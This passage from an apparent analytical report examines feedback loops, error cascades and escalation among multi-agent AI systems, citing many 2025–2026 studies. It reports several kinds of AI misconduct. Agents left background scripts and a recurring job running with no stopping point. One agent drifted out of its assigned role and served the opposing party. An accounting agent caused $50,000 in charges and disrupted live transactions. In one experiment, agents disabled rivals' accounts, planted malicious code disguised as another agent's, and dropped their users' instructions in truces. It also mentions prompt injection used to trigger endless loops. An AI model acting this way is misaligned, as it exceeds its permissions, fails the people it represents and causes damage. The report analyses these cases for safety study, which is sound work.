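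One A action leads to 0.5 B actions, which lead to 1.5 A actions. The gain per round trip is 1.5, so the average growth per step is √1.5, or about 1.22. This number is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It plays the same role as the branching ratio, so this chain can grow because the spectral radius is above 1.

Each of A's actions triggers half an action on average, so a tester who looked only at A might reasonably call it safe. Even the whole system's expected activity falls at first, from 1 action to 0.5, before rising to 1.5.

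Now suppose the team filters some of A's messages, so that each A action triggers only 0.3 B actions. The round trip then has a gain of 0.9, and the spectral radius falls to √0.9, or about 0.95. Starting from one A action, the expected number of A actions is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Each triggers 0.3 B actions, so there are 3 B actions and 13 actions in total.

Starting from one B action, the expected total is 40, with 10 B actions and 30 A actions. The starting point affects the size of the chain but not the spectral radius. The team can lower the spectral radius by changing either agent. Cutting B's 3 to 1.8 would also give a round-trip gain of 0.9, which may be useful if A belongs to somebody else.

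The same calculation works for any number of agents. Niu and colleagues use it to show that, when agents check their answers with each other, the links that improve accuracy can also spread errors. Suppose each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and each of these is right 65% of the time. An agent then needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. Suppose also that an agent holding a false claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, a network of 32 agents stays below a ratio of 1 only if each agent has fewer than 25 links, so 16 to 24 links would meet both requirements. If two-thirds of exposures lead to adoption, 16 links already give a ratio of 1.28, and no network meets both.

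This conflict arises because each new link adds messages. Niu and colleagues prove that the ratio does not depend on the number of links if every agent has a fixed message budget to divide among its neighbours and all agents are equally likely to adopt a claim.

The spectral radius only reflects paths that return to the agent where they started. In a one-way line of agents, where each passes messages only to the next, the spectral radius is zero, but an error can still travel the whole line and reach the final answer.

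### How quickly a chain grows

The branching ratio counts actions per action and contains no information about time. The Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, adds a clock. In its simplest form, the rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ mβe^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier events and tᵢ is the time of each. Events arrive from outside at the constant rate μ. Every event then raises the rate temporarily, and the rise fades over a typical period of 1/β, called the memory time. The total effect of one event is m further events, so m is the branching ratio again. If m is below 1, the average rate settles at μ/(1 − m).

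*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives the growth rate as β(m − 1) when the ratio m is above 1. If m is 1.2 and the memory time, 1/β, is one hour, activity doubles about every three and a half hours, and a person could probably step in. If the memory time is one second, activity doubles about every three and a half seconds.

Trading systems can be far faster than that. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* fitted a Hawkes process to data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found a ratio of about 0.80 and a memory time of about 167 microseconds. At that ratio, each event leads to about five events on average, including itself. If the ratio rose to 1.2 with the same memory time, activity would double roughly every 0.6 milliseconds. The fitted ratio could be too high, though, because fitting a Hawkes model can misattribute a surge of outside events to self-triggering.

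Sornette shows that the expected number of events in any finite period stays finite even when the ratio m is above 1, as long as m is finite. Zero-time loops in simulation engines, by contrast, can produce infinitely many events in a finite time. The usual requirement that m be below 1 is needed only for activity to settle at a steady average.

The ratio can also change over time, so a single estimate for a whole period may mislead. Sornette simulated systems with a ratio of 0.65 that rose to 1.35 for eight memory times and then fell back. Fitting a model with a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96. Someone who estimated the ratio this way from event logs would have concluded that it was always close to 1, when it was well below 1 except during one episode.

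Activity can also keep rising after the ratio has dropped below 1. Sornette applied the method to South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. People who fell ill from 28 May onward infected fewer than one other person each on average, but new cases peaked later because infections from earlier patients were still appearing. If agents respond slowly, a fix could likewise appear to fail for a while after it had worked.

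### What happens when the targets run out

Growth slows if each agent can act only once. As more agents act, more messages reach agents that have already acted, so the effective ratio is roughly m times the fraction that haven't. In a large group where any agent can reach any other, an initial ratio of 1.5 falls to 1 when a third of the agents have acted. Actions already under way still trigger others, and about 58% of agents have acted by the end. This fraction equals the survival probability at the same initial ratio because, with Poisson offspring, both satisfy the same equation.

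In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out.

How far a false claim eventually spreads can matter more than whether it meets the condition for initial growth. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread among agents that reuse one another's output. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, and an agent that doesn't hold it may pick it up from each neighbour that does, with probability β. The claim grows at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication network. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to pick up the claim.

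Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four ways of arranging LLM agents. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025. The agents hardly ever dropped the false claim, so any closed path between them would satisfy the growth condition. In the fitted runs, between 82% and 100% of the agents ended up with the claim. Checking whether the ratio exceeds 1 adds little for groups like these, since it almost always will.

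Saturation does not stop a chain reaction when agents can act repeatedly. The two booksellers could keep changing their prices indefinitely, and A and B can do the same with their replies.

### Measurements on groups of AI agents

The largest body of data comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) examined 223,316 comments from the site's first week. Posts that received any comments averaged 5.57 direct replies. Comments on those posts averaged 0.153 replies each, and replies to those comments averaged 0.008.

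Only 9.6% of comments received an answer, compared with 36% in a sample from Reddit. The median delay before an answer was 4.55 seconds, so the agents could exchange comments quickly but seldom did. The ratio for comment chains was far below 1, and long back-and-forth conversations were very rare.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a similar pattern, with 0.07 replies per comment. The pattern also seems to have lasted. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 19.6 million comments over Moltbook's first eight months. In a branching process with a ratio of 1, the depth and width of a discussion with n comments would both grow as √n. On Moltbook, depth grew only as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, so large discussions consisted mostly of separate replies to the original post.

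De Marzo and colleagues left discussions with 100 or more comments out of this analysis. These made up 0.49% of posts but about 62% of all comments, so some very long exchanges may be missing.

These results are reassuring about Moltbook, but they may not apply to workplace agents. Eziz suggests that Moltbook's agents rarely return to a thread, though the site's ranking system or the agents' schedules could also explain the lack of replies. If a company notifies its agents of every reply and expects an answer, it removes the most likely reason for the low ratio.

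Russo studied a different kind of chain, in which a fault passes between pieces of code. In one of Russo's invented examples, an agent rewrites a billing function and accidentally leaves out the last day of the period. A second agent working on the same file finds that its own test now fails, and makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its function too. Reverting the first change then no longer fixes the software, and a third agent can copy the mistake from the second.

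To see how much opportunity faults had to spread between changes, Russo reconstructed 33,105 changes that coding agents had proposed in 2,731 public software projects. Russo counted two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. If a fault crosses each link with probability q, the branching ratio is qκ, where κ is the average number of other links at a change that the fault has reached through one link.

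This number can be much larger than the average number of links per change, because heavily linked changes are easier to reach and have more links to follow onward. Across all the projects combined, a change had 2.6 links on average, but a change reached through a link had about 108 further links.

Thirteen projects contained 42.5% of all the changes, and each would have a ratio above 1 if faults crossed 5% of links. But Russo didn't measure how often faults actually cross links, so the study shows only where chains could grow. The link count may also exaggerate the danger because it covers seven months of work and ignores the order of events. It therefore includes routes that would require a fault to reach a change after that change had closed. In the project with the most links per change, 96% of the links ran through documentation and files that control automated testing, where faults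 may be less likely to spread.

Niu and colleagues measured how often errors spread from one agent to another. They gave six copies of the model grok-4.3 36 fictional yes-or-no problems, planted a false claim with one copy and counted how many neighbours adopted it directly. With two links per agent, an average of 0.667 neighbours adopted the claim. The average rose to 1.333 with four links and 1.667 with five. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim in every arrangement, so the extra links account for the whole increase.

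Niu and colleagues let the full cascades run on 12 of the problems. The claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five. With five links, that is 1.67 of the five other agents, about as many as direct adoptions alone would give. The first-step ratio suggested continued growth, but a group of six has little room for it, and 12 problems are too few to learn much about rare large cascades.

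*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) also used six agents, but ran them for five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. The estimated ratio for false claims was 1.08. It fell to 0.81 after Jamshidi added a defence that checked claims against outside sources, reduced trust in unreliable agents and isolated some of them. In networks with a few highly connected agents, the defence lowered the ratio from 1.21 to 0.92. It also cut the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. This is probably the more useful result, because claims multiply by only about 1.5 over five rounds at a ratio of 1.08, so crossing 1 makes little practical difference in a run this short.

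Larger teams can produce much larger cascades. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 LLM agents working on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. They grouped actions that traced back to the same original claim into cascades. Most cascades were small, but the largest contained 1,320 actions. The size of the largest cascade in a run grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85.

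Venkatesh and Cui interpret the wide range of cascade sizes as a sign that the teams operate near a ratio of 1, but the evidence is mixed. In a simple branching process with a ratio of 1, the probability of a cascade falls with its size as a power law with an exponent of 1.5, whereas they measured an exponent of about 2.2. They also gave larger teams larger sets of tasks, which may explain some of the growth in the biggest cascades.

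*World Model Science* (2026) looked for such a boundary more directly, in 22 experiments on errors that build up during long tasks. More demanding conditions made errors last longer and spread to later steps that depended on them. But the experiments didn't reveal a sharp boundary, and the measures that reduced the errors varied by setting.

### When responses aren't independent

All the survival figures assume that each action's effects are independent of the others. That assumption is doubtful for agents that run on the same model, because they may all fall for the same message or all ignore it.

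Suppose ten agents see every action and each has a 15% chance of responding, which makes the ratio 1.5. If they decide independently, about 63% of chains survive. If all ten always make the same choice, an action draws ten responses 15% of the time and none otherwise. The ratio is still 1.5, but only about 9% of chains survive. Ten test chains in a row would almost never all die out with independent agents, but they would 37% of the time with agents that always make the same choice. With those agents, the first chain to take off would jump from one action to ten in a single step.

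Popularity also breaks the assumption. Venkatesh and Cui found that agents were more likely to work on a claim if others had already done so, and that this tendency was stronger in larger teams. A chain that attracts many agents early may therefore have a higher ratio later, so judging it by its first few steps would underestimate the danger. Because attention is limited, its success may also leave too little for other chains.

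Agents that remember earlier exchanges can change their behaviour during a chain. An agent might answer the first five messages politely and then stop, or come to trust a claim because it has seen it five times. Russo treats the crossing probability as fixed for simplicity, but notes that an agent can respond differently to the same link after new messages or test results.

The ratio can be zero even in a system capable of a very large chain reaction. If every agent waits until two others have acted, a single test action sets off nothing, but two at once might set off the whole group.

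## Conversation and retry loops among language-model agents

In the toy case, A applied the same rule to the thousandth message as to the first. An LLM agent can behave differently as a loop goes on because its input keeps changing. Each time the agent has to act, its software sends the model the conversation so far, the model writes a continuation, and the software adds that to the conversation. A loop between two LLM agents can therefore change subject, slow down or end without anyone changing a rule.

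The loop also uses more computation per message as it continues. Suppose two agents exchange 100 messages of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They write 20,000 tokens in total, but if the model rereads the whole conversation before each message, it reads 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 99), or 990,000 tokens. Many agents compress old messages to reduce this rereading, but compression may also remove the evidence that they are repeating themselves.

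### Why the replies keep coming

By default, a chat model responds to a message with another message. The surrounding program calls the model when something arrives, and the model returns text, so the program needs a special way to let it stay silent. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos*. An agent with nothing to do still has to answer, so it returns a fixed phrase that the software hides.

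Training may strengthen the habit of replying. Developers mostly train chat models for conversations with people, and *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could make them too accommodating towards other agents. But the habit only matters if a message reaches the agent. Agents on Moltbook seldom answered comments, perhaps because nothing brought them back to the thread.

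The model's output often determines when an agent program stops as well. A typical program calls the model, runs any tool the model requests, such as a search, and calls the model again with the result. It finishes when the model returns ordinary text instead of another request. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops without limits, gives an example from a sample assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

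Some models are bad at ending a task. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the processing of genetic data, an open model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. The developers added a check that detected the repetition and prompted the model to write a summary. The check was triggered 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops ran until they reached a cap on calls.

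### Four attempts to start a loop

Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. When two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, their owner panicked and shut one down. There was no true loop, because a user had been stepping in every few messages to make the agents write more. Shapira and colleagues admit that the owner overreacted, but the incident prompted them to try to create a real loop.

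They made four attempts with two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the model Kimi K2.5. The requests came from someone who didn't own the agents.

Ash was first asked to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and reported that the files were stable. This request could not sustain a loop, because checking a file doesn't modify it.

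The second request was for Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file, so that each check would change the file it was checking. Ash wrote two small background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, then started both and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a condition for ending.

This moved the loop out of the model and into ordinary code. The programs could run without using tokens, but they could not determine when they had run long enough. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources, conflicts between programs and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. It then left the existing programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

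In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, labelled with its own user ID, and treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash described the mistake precisely but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

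Flux was reacting to its own output, much like the agent that summarises its own summaries. Unlike a fixed rule, which would have continued until someone changed it, Flux got out of the loop by itself. The same flexibility had earlier let it invent the twin.

The fourth request set up a mutual relay in which Ash and Flux were to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, starting with a question about how agents coordinate. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Flux scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

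The relay was long but slow. It used about 6,700 tokens a day, so if the messages averaged 200 tokens, the agents sent one roughly every 43 minutes. It is weak evidence that agents fall into loops spontaneously, because the researcher had told both of them to keep replying. It does show that someone with no authority over the agents could start a loop at the owner's expense, and that neither agent questioned the lack of a stopping point.

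Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing. This seems too strong for the file check, which ended properly after a few minutes. The two scripts and Flux's scheduled job are probably more worrying than the conversations, because a permanent program can outlast the conversation that produced it and an owner may not know to look for it.

Attackers may be able to start loops more reliably. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an agent reads) caused endless action loops with a success rate above 80%.

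### Agents that adopt each other's roles

A conversation can fail even if it ends on time. Shekkizhar and colleagues call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors the agent it is talking to. In one example, a customer's agent negotiating with a hotel's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

The experiments tested 66 configurations, made from 22 customer models and three seller models. The agents negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, and other conversations covered medical advice. Each agent had private goals and a tool for ending the conversation. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether either agent had abandoned its role in the resulting conversations, which numbered more than 2,500.

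Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for other models. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the rate (32.7% versus 32.9%). Two Llama 3.1 models echoed in 11.5% and 9.1% of conversations, less often than many larger commercial models.

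Echoing typically began after seven or more turns. One would expect this if imitation reinforces itself, since each message in the wrong role becomes part of the text that both agents respond to next. The customer's agent was more likely to echo than the seller's. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this may be because the models saw more training text written from a company's point of view.

The judge agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations. That is enough to establish that a 70% echoing rate is a real problem, but rates near 5% could be mostly the judge's mistakes. The same caution applies to the most successful remedy, which required structured responses at selected points and reduced echoing to 9%. Explicit instructions to stay in role helped less.

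About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in these. A company that tracked only completed bookings would therefore have missed the problem. The party that the echoing agent was supposed to represent may get worse terms.

### Different words, similar meanings

Echoing can occur only when an agent has a role to abandon. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) removed roles and tasks almost entirely. They had three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. Each copy had an assigned identity, a record of recent messages and a memory from which the software retrieved older messages, but received no new information from outside the conversation.

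To measure how far a conversation moved, they divided it into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If e₁ is the embedding of the first block and eₜ that of block t, the distance between them is

1 − cos(eₜ, e₁),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. A distance of 0 means that they point the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they are at right angles.

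Across 15 runs with five models, the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192, even though the agents kept introducing new words. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse and found it in all 73 conditions they tested. Someone monitoring the conversation by counting new words would have thought it was still progressing.

Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, moved further from their starting points, by 0.140 on the same scale. They also scored 0.313 higher on the Vendi score, a measure of how many different meanings a stretch of text contains. The agents' score fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of a run. The two Vendi comparisons divide the text differently, so their results can be compared only roughly, but they suggest that the agents' conversations were narrow from the start and that looping narrowed them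 only slightly.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably widened the range of meanings. Some results were striking:

- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 2 gave the model Phi-4 about 36 times as many different words. Its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because near-random text has much the same average meaning everywhere.
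- Adjusting a model's internal activity to make it less eager to agree cut its bias towards compliance by 58% but didn't reduce the collapse.
- Training a model to produce more diverse output did make separate runs differ more from each other, but only because each run repeated its own kind of nonsense.

Most conditions had only three runs, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement. They suggest that no easy fix exists, but they are weaker evidence that nothing works.

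The cause seems to be the feedback from output to input rather than social interaction, since a single model that kept processing its own output levelled off in a similar way. Inside Llama 3 8B, Kong and colleagues found components that detect earlier occurrences of a pattern and promote whatever followed it last time. In 759 such events, the earlier sequence was the model's top prediction 61% of the time. Common words from the start of a run also survived, while rare ones disappeared.

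Kong and colleagues connect this to Alan Turing's question of whether an idea injected into a machine could set off more and more ideas, like a neutron in a supercritical nuclear pile. Their systems behaved as if subcritical, in that the conversations did not keep diverging even when the researchers injected random material every 30 rounds. The messages never stopped, however, because the software gave every agent a turn in every round. A loop can therefore keep producing messages indefinitely even though any new idea in it fades.

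This matters for a group of agents left alone to come up with research ideas, because it may keep producing new wording long after it has stopped exploring. If a group has a fixed task, its owner may want some narrowing. The experiments didn't test either case directly.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, their conversations tended to drift towards consciousness, then towards gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended with little more than symbols. Anthropic reported this in the model's 2025 system card, a document describing its behaviour and safety tests, and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

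Later models from other companies also reach spiritual bliss. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign completed dialogues between models to one of six phases, and counted the last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", as spiritual bliss. Dialogues between copies of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it before the halfway point and stayed there, while some other dialogues never reached it.

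The six phases used for scoring all lie on a path towards bliss, so a judge restricted to them can't easily report that a conversation settled somewhere else. The researchers also compared embeddings of the dialogues, which don't depend on the judge. Each model's dialogues began in one region and ended in another, and the end regions of different models only partly overlapped, so the models seem to have several attractors, of which spiritual bliss is the best known.

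*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the emotions in conversations from six models. These are the scores for admiration:

| Model | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.059 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.064 | 0.161 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.046 | 0.097 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Nemotron | 0.028 | 0.019 |

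Admiration at least doubled in four models and fell slightly in the other two. Kong and colleagues found a similar split among the four models they compared. Three became warmer over a run, but GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. All four asked more questions over time, which would help keep a conversation going.

Two copies of a model that keep thanking each other do little damage beyond the cost of running them. Growing mutual admiration would be a bigger problem among agents that are supposed to check each other's work, because it could make them less likely to object.

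### Retrying a failed step

A retry loop needs only one agent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 2 when p is 50% and 10 when p is 10%. But if the cause of the failure persists, such as a missing field in a form, p is zero and the loop continues until something stops it.

A retry loop in a conventional program is easy to recognise because the program usually repeats the same request. An LLM agent can reword the request, choose another tool or change the format, so each retry may look like a new idea. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a set of scientific tasks that require tools, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.55 tool calls on average and got 23.4% of the answers right, while GPT-5 made 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right. Weaker models often called similar tools again without getting any new information.

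The researchers concluded from 6,617 errors that the important difference between models was whether they could recover from a mistake, since strong models made mistakes too. Training on examples of scientific tool use reduced the number of calls and raised accuracy by about 7%. This suggests that some retry loops result from a lack of skill and will become rarer as models improve. But better models won't help where the surrounding program does the retrying. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes a planner that calls its model repeatedly until it gets a usable plan, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

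A single retry can also do harm if the first attempt worked. For example, if an agent books a room, the confirmation times out and the agent books again, the customer ends up with two rooms. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a remedy. After an unclear result, the software checks whether the action has already taken effect, and the agent retries only if it hasn't. This made agents more reliable without changing the model.

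The most expensive retry loop described here happened at a global financial-services company. Google's security company Mandiant reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) summarises it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounting ledger and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry in a field with no data. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed.

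The agent, which nobody had attacked, then repeatedly tried to force a correction. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

These figures work out at more than four calls a second and roughly $3.30 per call. The relay between Ash and Flux lasted over 200 times as long, but each round was slow and cheap. The accounting agent ran so fast that even someone checking the bill every hour would have been too late. The disruption to transactions had a separate cause, the agent's permission to change the databases. If it had only been allowed to propose corrections, it could still have wasted the money, but it couldn't have altered the company's records.

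Corrupted records are an ordinary hazard in accounting, and a tester who gave the agent one might well have seen the loop begin. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because there was no adversary, but that is true of tests that only imitate attackers.

### When further attempts help

Agents also get difficult work done by retrying. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that set up an email service by itself over several hours. It researched providers, chose suitable tools, found that some of its assumptions were wrong and worked through a series of fixes. The failures gave the agent new information, and there was a clear test of success, which was whether the email account worked. This distinguished its retries from the accounting agent's loop, though from outside both might have looked like one failure after another.

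The coordination protocol that Ash and Flux wrote is harder to judge. Nobody had asked for it, and Shapira and colleagues treat it as an example of agents using resources for unintended tasks. It could still have been worth 60,000 tokens if it helped the agents work together later, but the fact that they wrote it doesn't prove that it did.

Even with a clear task, more discussion can make the result worse. *What are you talking about* (2026), by Miroslaw Staron, describes experiments in which one agent designed a program and another wrote it. Staron and colleagues tried 12 pairings of seven open models on a small mathematical game in C. In some pairs, the programmer copied the designer's text, which produced high scores on standard similarity measures and could have been mistaken for agreement.

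Only one pair, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, found the correct solution immediately and kept it to the end. Several others, including two copies of Llama 3.3, also started with the correct solution but drifted to other code or related number theory and never returned to it. The best time to stop those pairs was right after the first round. The task was small, so the ranking of the pairs may not apply to larger projects.

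## Escalation between agents with incompatible goals

Unlike the damaged record that the accounting agent struggled with for 15,000 calls, another agent can reverse an agent's changes. Suppose one agent has to keep a company's home page in English and another has to keep it in French. They will undo each other's changes for as long as they run, like the two agents that kept shortening and lengthening the same paragraphs.

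Two agents can keep undoing each other's changes like this for years without the conflict getting worse. It escalates when one agent treats the other's correction as interference and responds more strongly. The first agent might start checking the page every minute, then lock it, then remove the second agent's permission to edit. Each step leaves the second agent further from its goal, which gives it a reason to respond more strongly too.

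A simple model separates the two patterns. Let the strength of each response be

a + kx,

where x is the strength of the other agent's last action. The baseline, a, is how strongly an agent acts whatever the other does. The responsiveness, k, is how much it adds for each unit of provocation.

Suppose the baseline a is 2 for both agents. If k is 0, there is no feedback, and the agents steadily undo each other's work with a strength of 2. If k is 0.5, the responses level off at 4, and if k is 0.9, they level off at 20. If k is 1, each response is 2 units stronger than the last, and above 1 the growth accelerates until something limits it. Very forceful behaviour can therefore come from a high baseline without feedback or from a low baseline amplified by feedback.

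### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's bots, programs that do routine editing such as repairing links, have left a long public record of undoing each other's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts, which are edits that undo a change by restoring an earlier version of the page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times each on average, compared with 3 times for humans. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

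Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that these averages don't show that bots fight more than people, because bots make far more edits. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. But the researchers concluded that well-meant bots could end up in wasteful conflicts, partly because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed this after examining 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions up to 2016. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and 95.8% were routine maintenance of links and redirects (pages that forward readers from one title to another).

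In 2009, for example, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash in the title. An old redirect still pointed to the previous name, so a bot called Xqbot updated it. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. By the usual definition, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but the two bots were doing the same job with the same code. A triggering graph of these events would have an arrow from each renaming to a bot's edit, but no arrow between the bots.

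Geiger and Halfaker also found some real loops:

- FrescoBot shortened links that were longer than necessary, while Mathbot wrote the long versions back when it updated its lists of mathematical topics. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts.
- In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. They made 41 reverts in four days on a single article, and 396 in total.

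Neither loop escalated, since the last revert was no more forceful than the first. The loops ran at very different speeds mostly because of the bots' schedules, as FrescoBot ran only every month or two. The developers didn't disagree about what the bots should do, and both loops ended after someone told the developers about the problem.

The two studies agree on the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues also traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between language editions, and thought the conflict had probably ended after 2013, when those links moved to a central database. But they followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on a particular page. Two bots that tidy thousands of pages can revert each other many times without going back and forth on any single page.

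Anyone who counts loops from a log can make the same mistake. Geiger and Halfaker kept only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other on the same page. This left about 30,600 reverts, but they identified roughly 90% of these as routine work, mainly from the notes that bots leave with their edits. The remaining 3,007 were about 0.5% of all reverts between bots in articles, and Geiger and Halfaker's most cautious upper limit for real conflict was 4%.

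A back-and-forth pattern is therefore a reason to investigate, but it counts as a loop only if there is evidence that each action caused the next. Counting reverts can also miss loops, because it detects only exact restorations. For example, it would miss two LLM agents that kept rewriting each other's paragraphs in new words.

### Three agents and one backend

LLM agents can choose from a much wider range of responses than Wikipedia's bots. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript). The agents worked on separate virtual machines and initially didn't know about each other. Researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and observed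 the agents for four hours in each episode.

In every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were also just following instructions. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. Agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code, some of it disguised as another agent's.

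The agents had escalated from undoing each other's actions to attacking each other's ability to act. Such an attack can look like a solution because an agent without access can't keep fighting. One copy of the model Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access. It recognised that this was aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

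Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** an agent locked its rivals out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still unresolved after four hours.

Of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

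Mythos 5's 98% truce rate makes it look more peaceful than it was, because it includes some episodes in which a Mythos agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner. In a real company, a temporary lockout could do damage before the agents reached a truce.

Agents reached truces when they realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. They communicated through the same shared environment they had fought in, leaving messages in text files or in notes attached to code changes. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

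Some truces still failed the users who had assigned the work. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to find which language produced the fastest application. One Rust agent proposed the tournament expecting Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing favourable measures. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users therefore wouldn't have got what they asked for.

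The researchers had created the conflict by assigning contradictory tasks and had given the agents the administrator access that made the sabotage possible. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts happen. The experiment tested only Claude models. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, blames the combination of intelligence, autonomy and excessive privilege.

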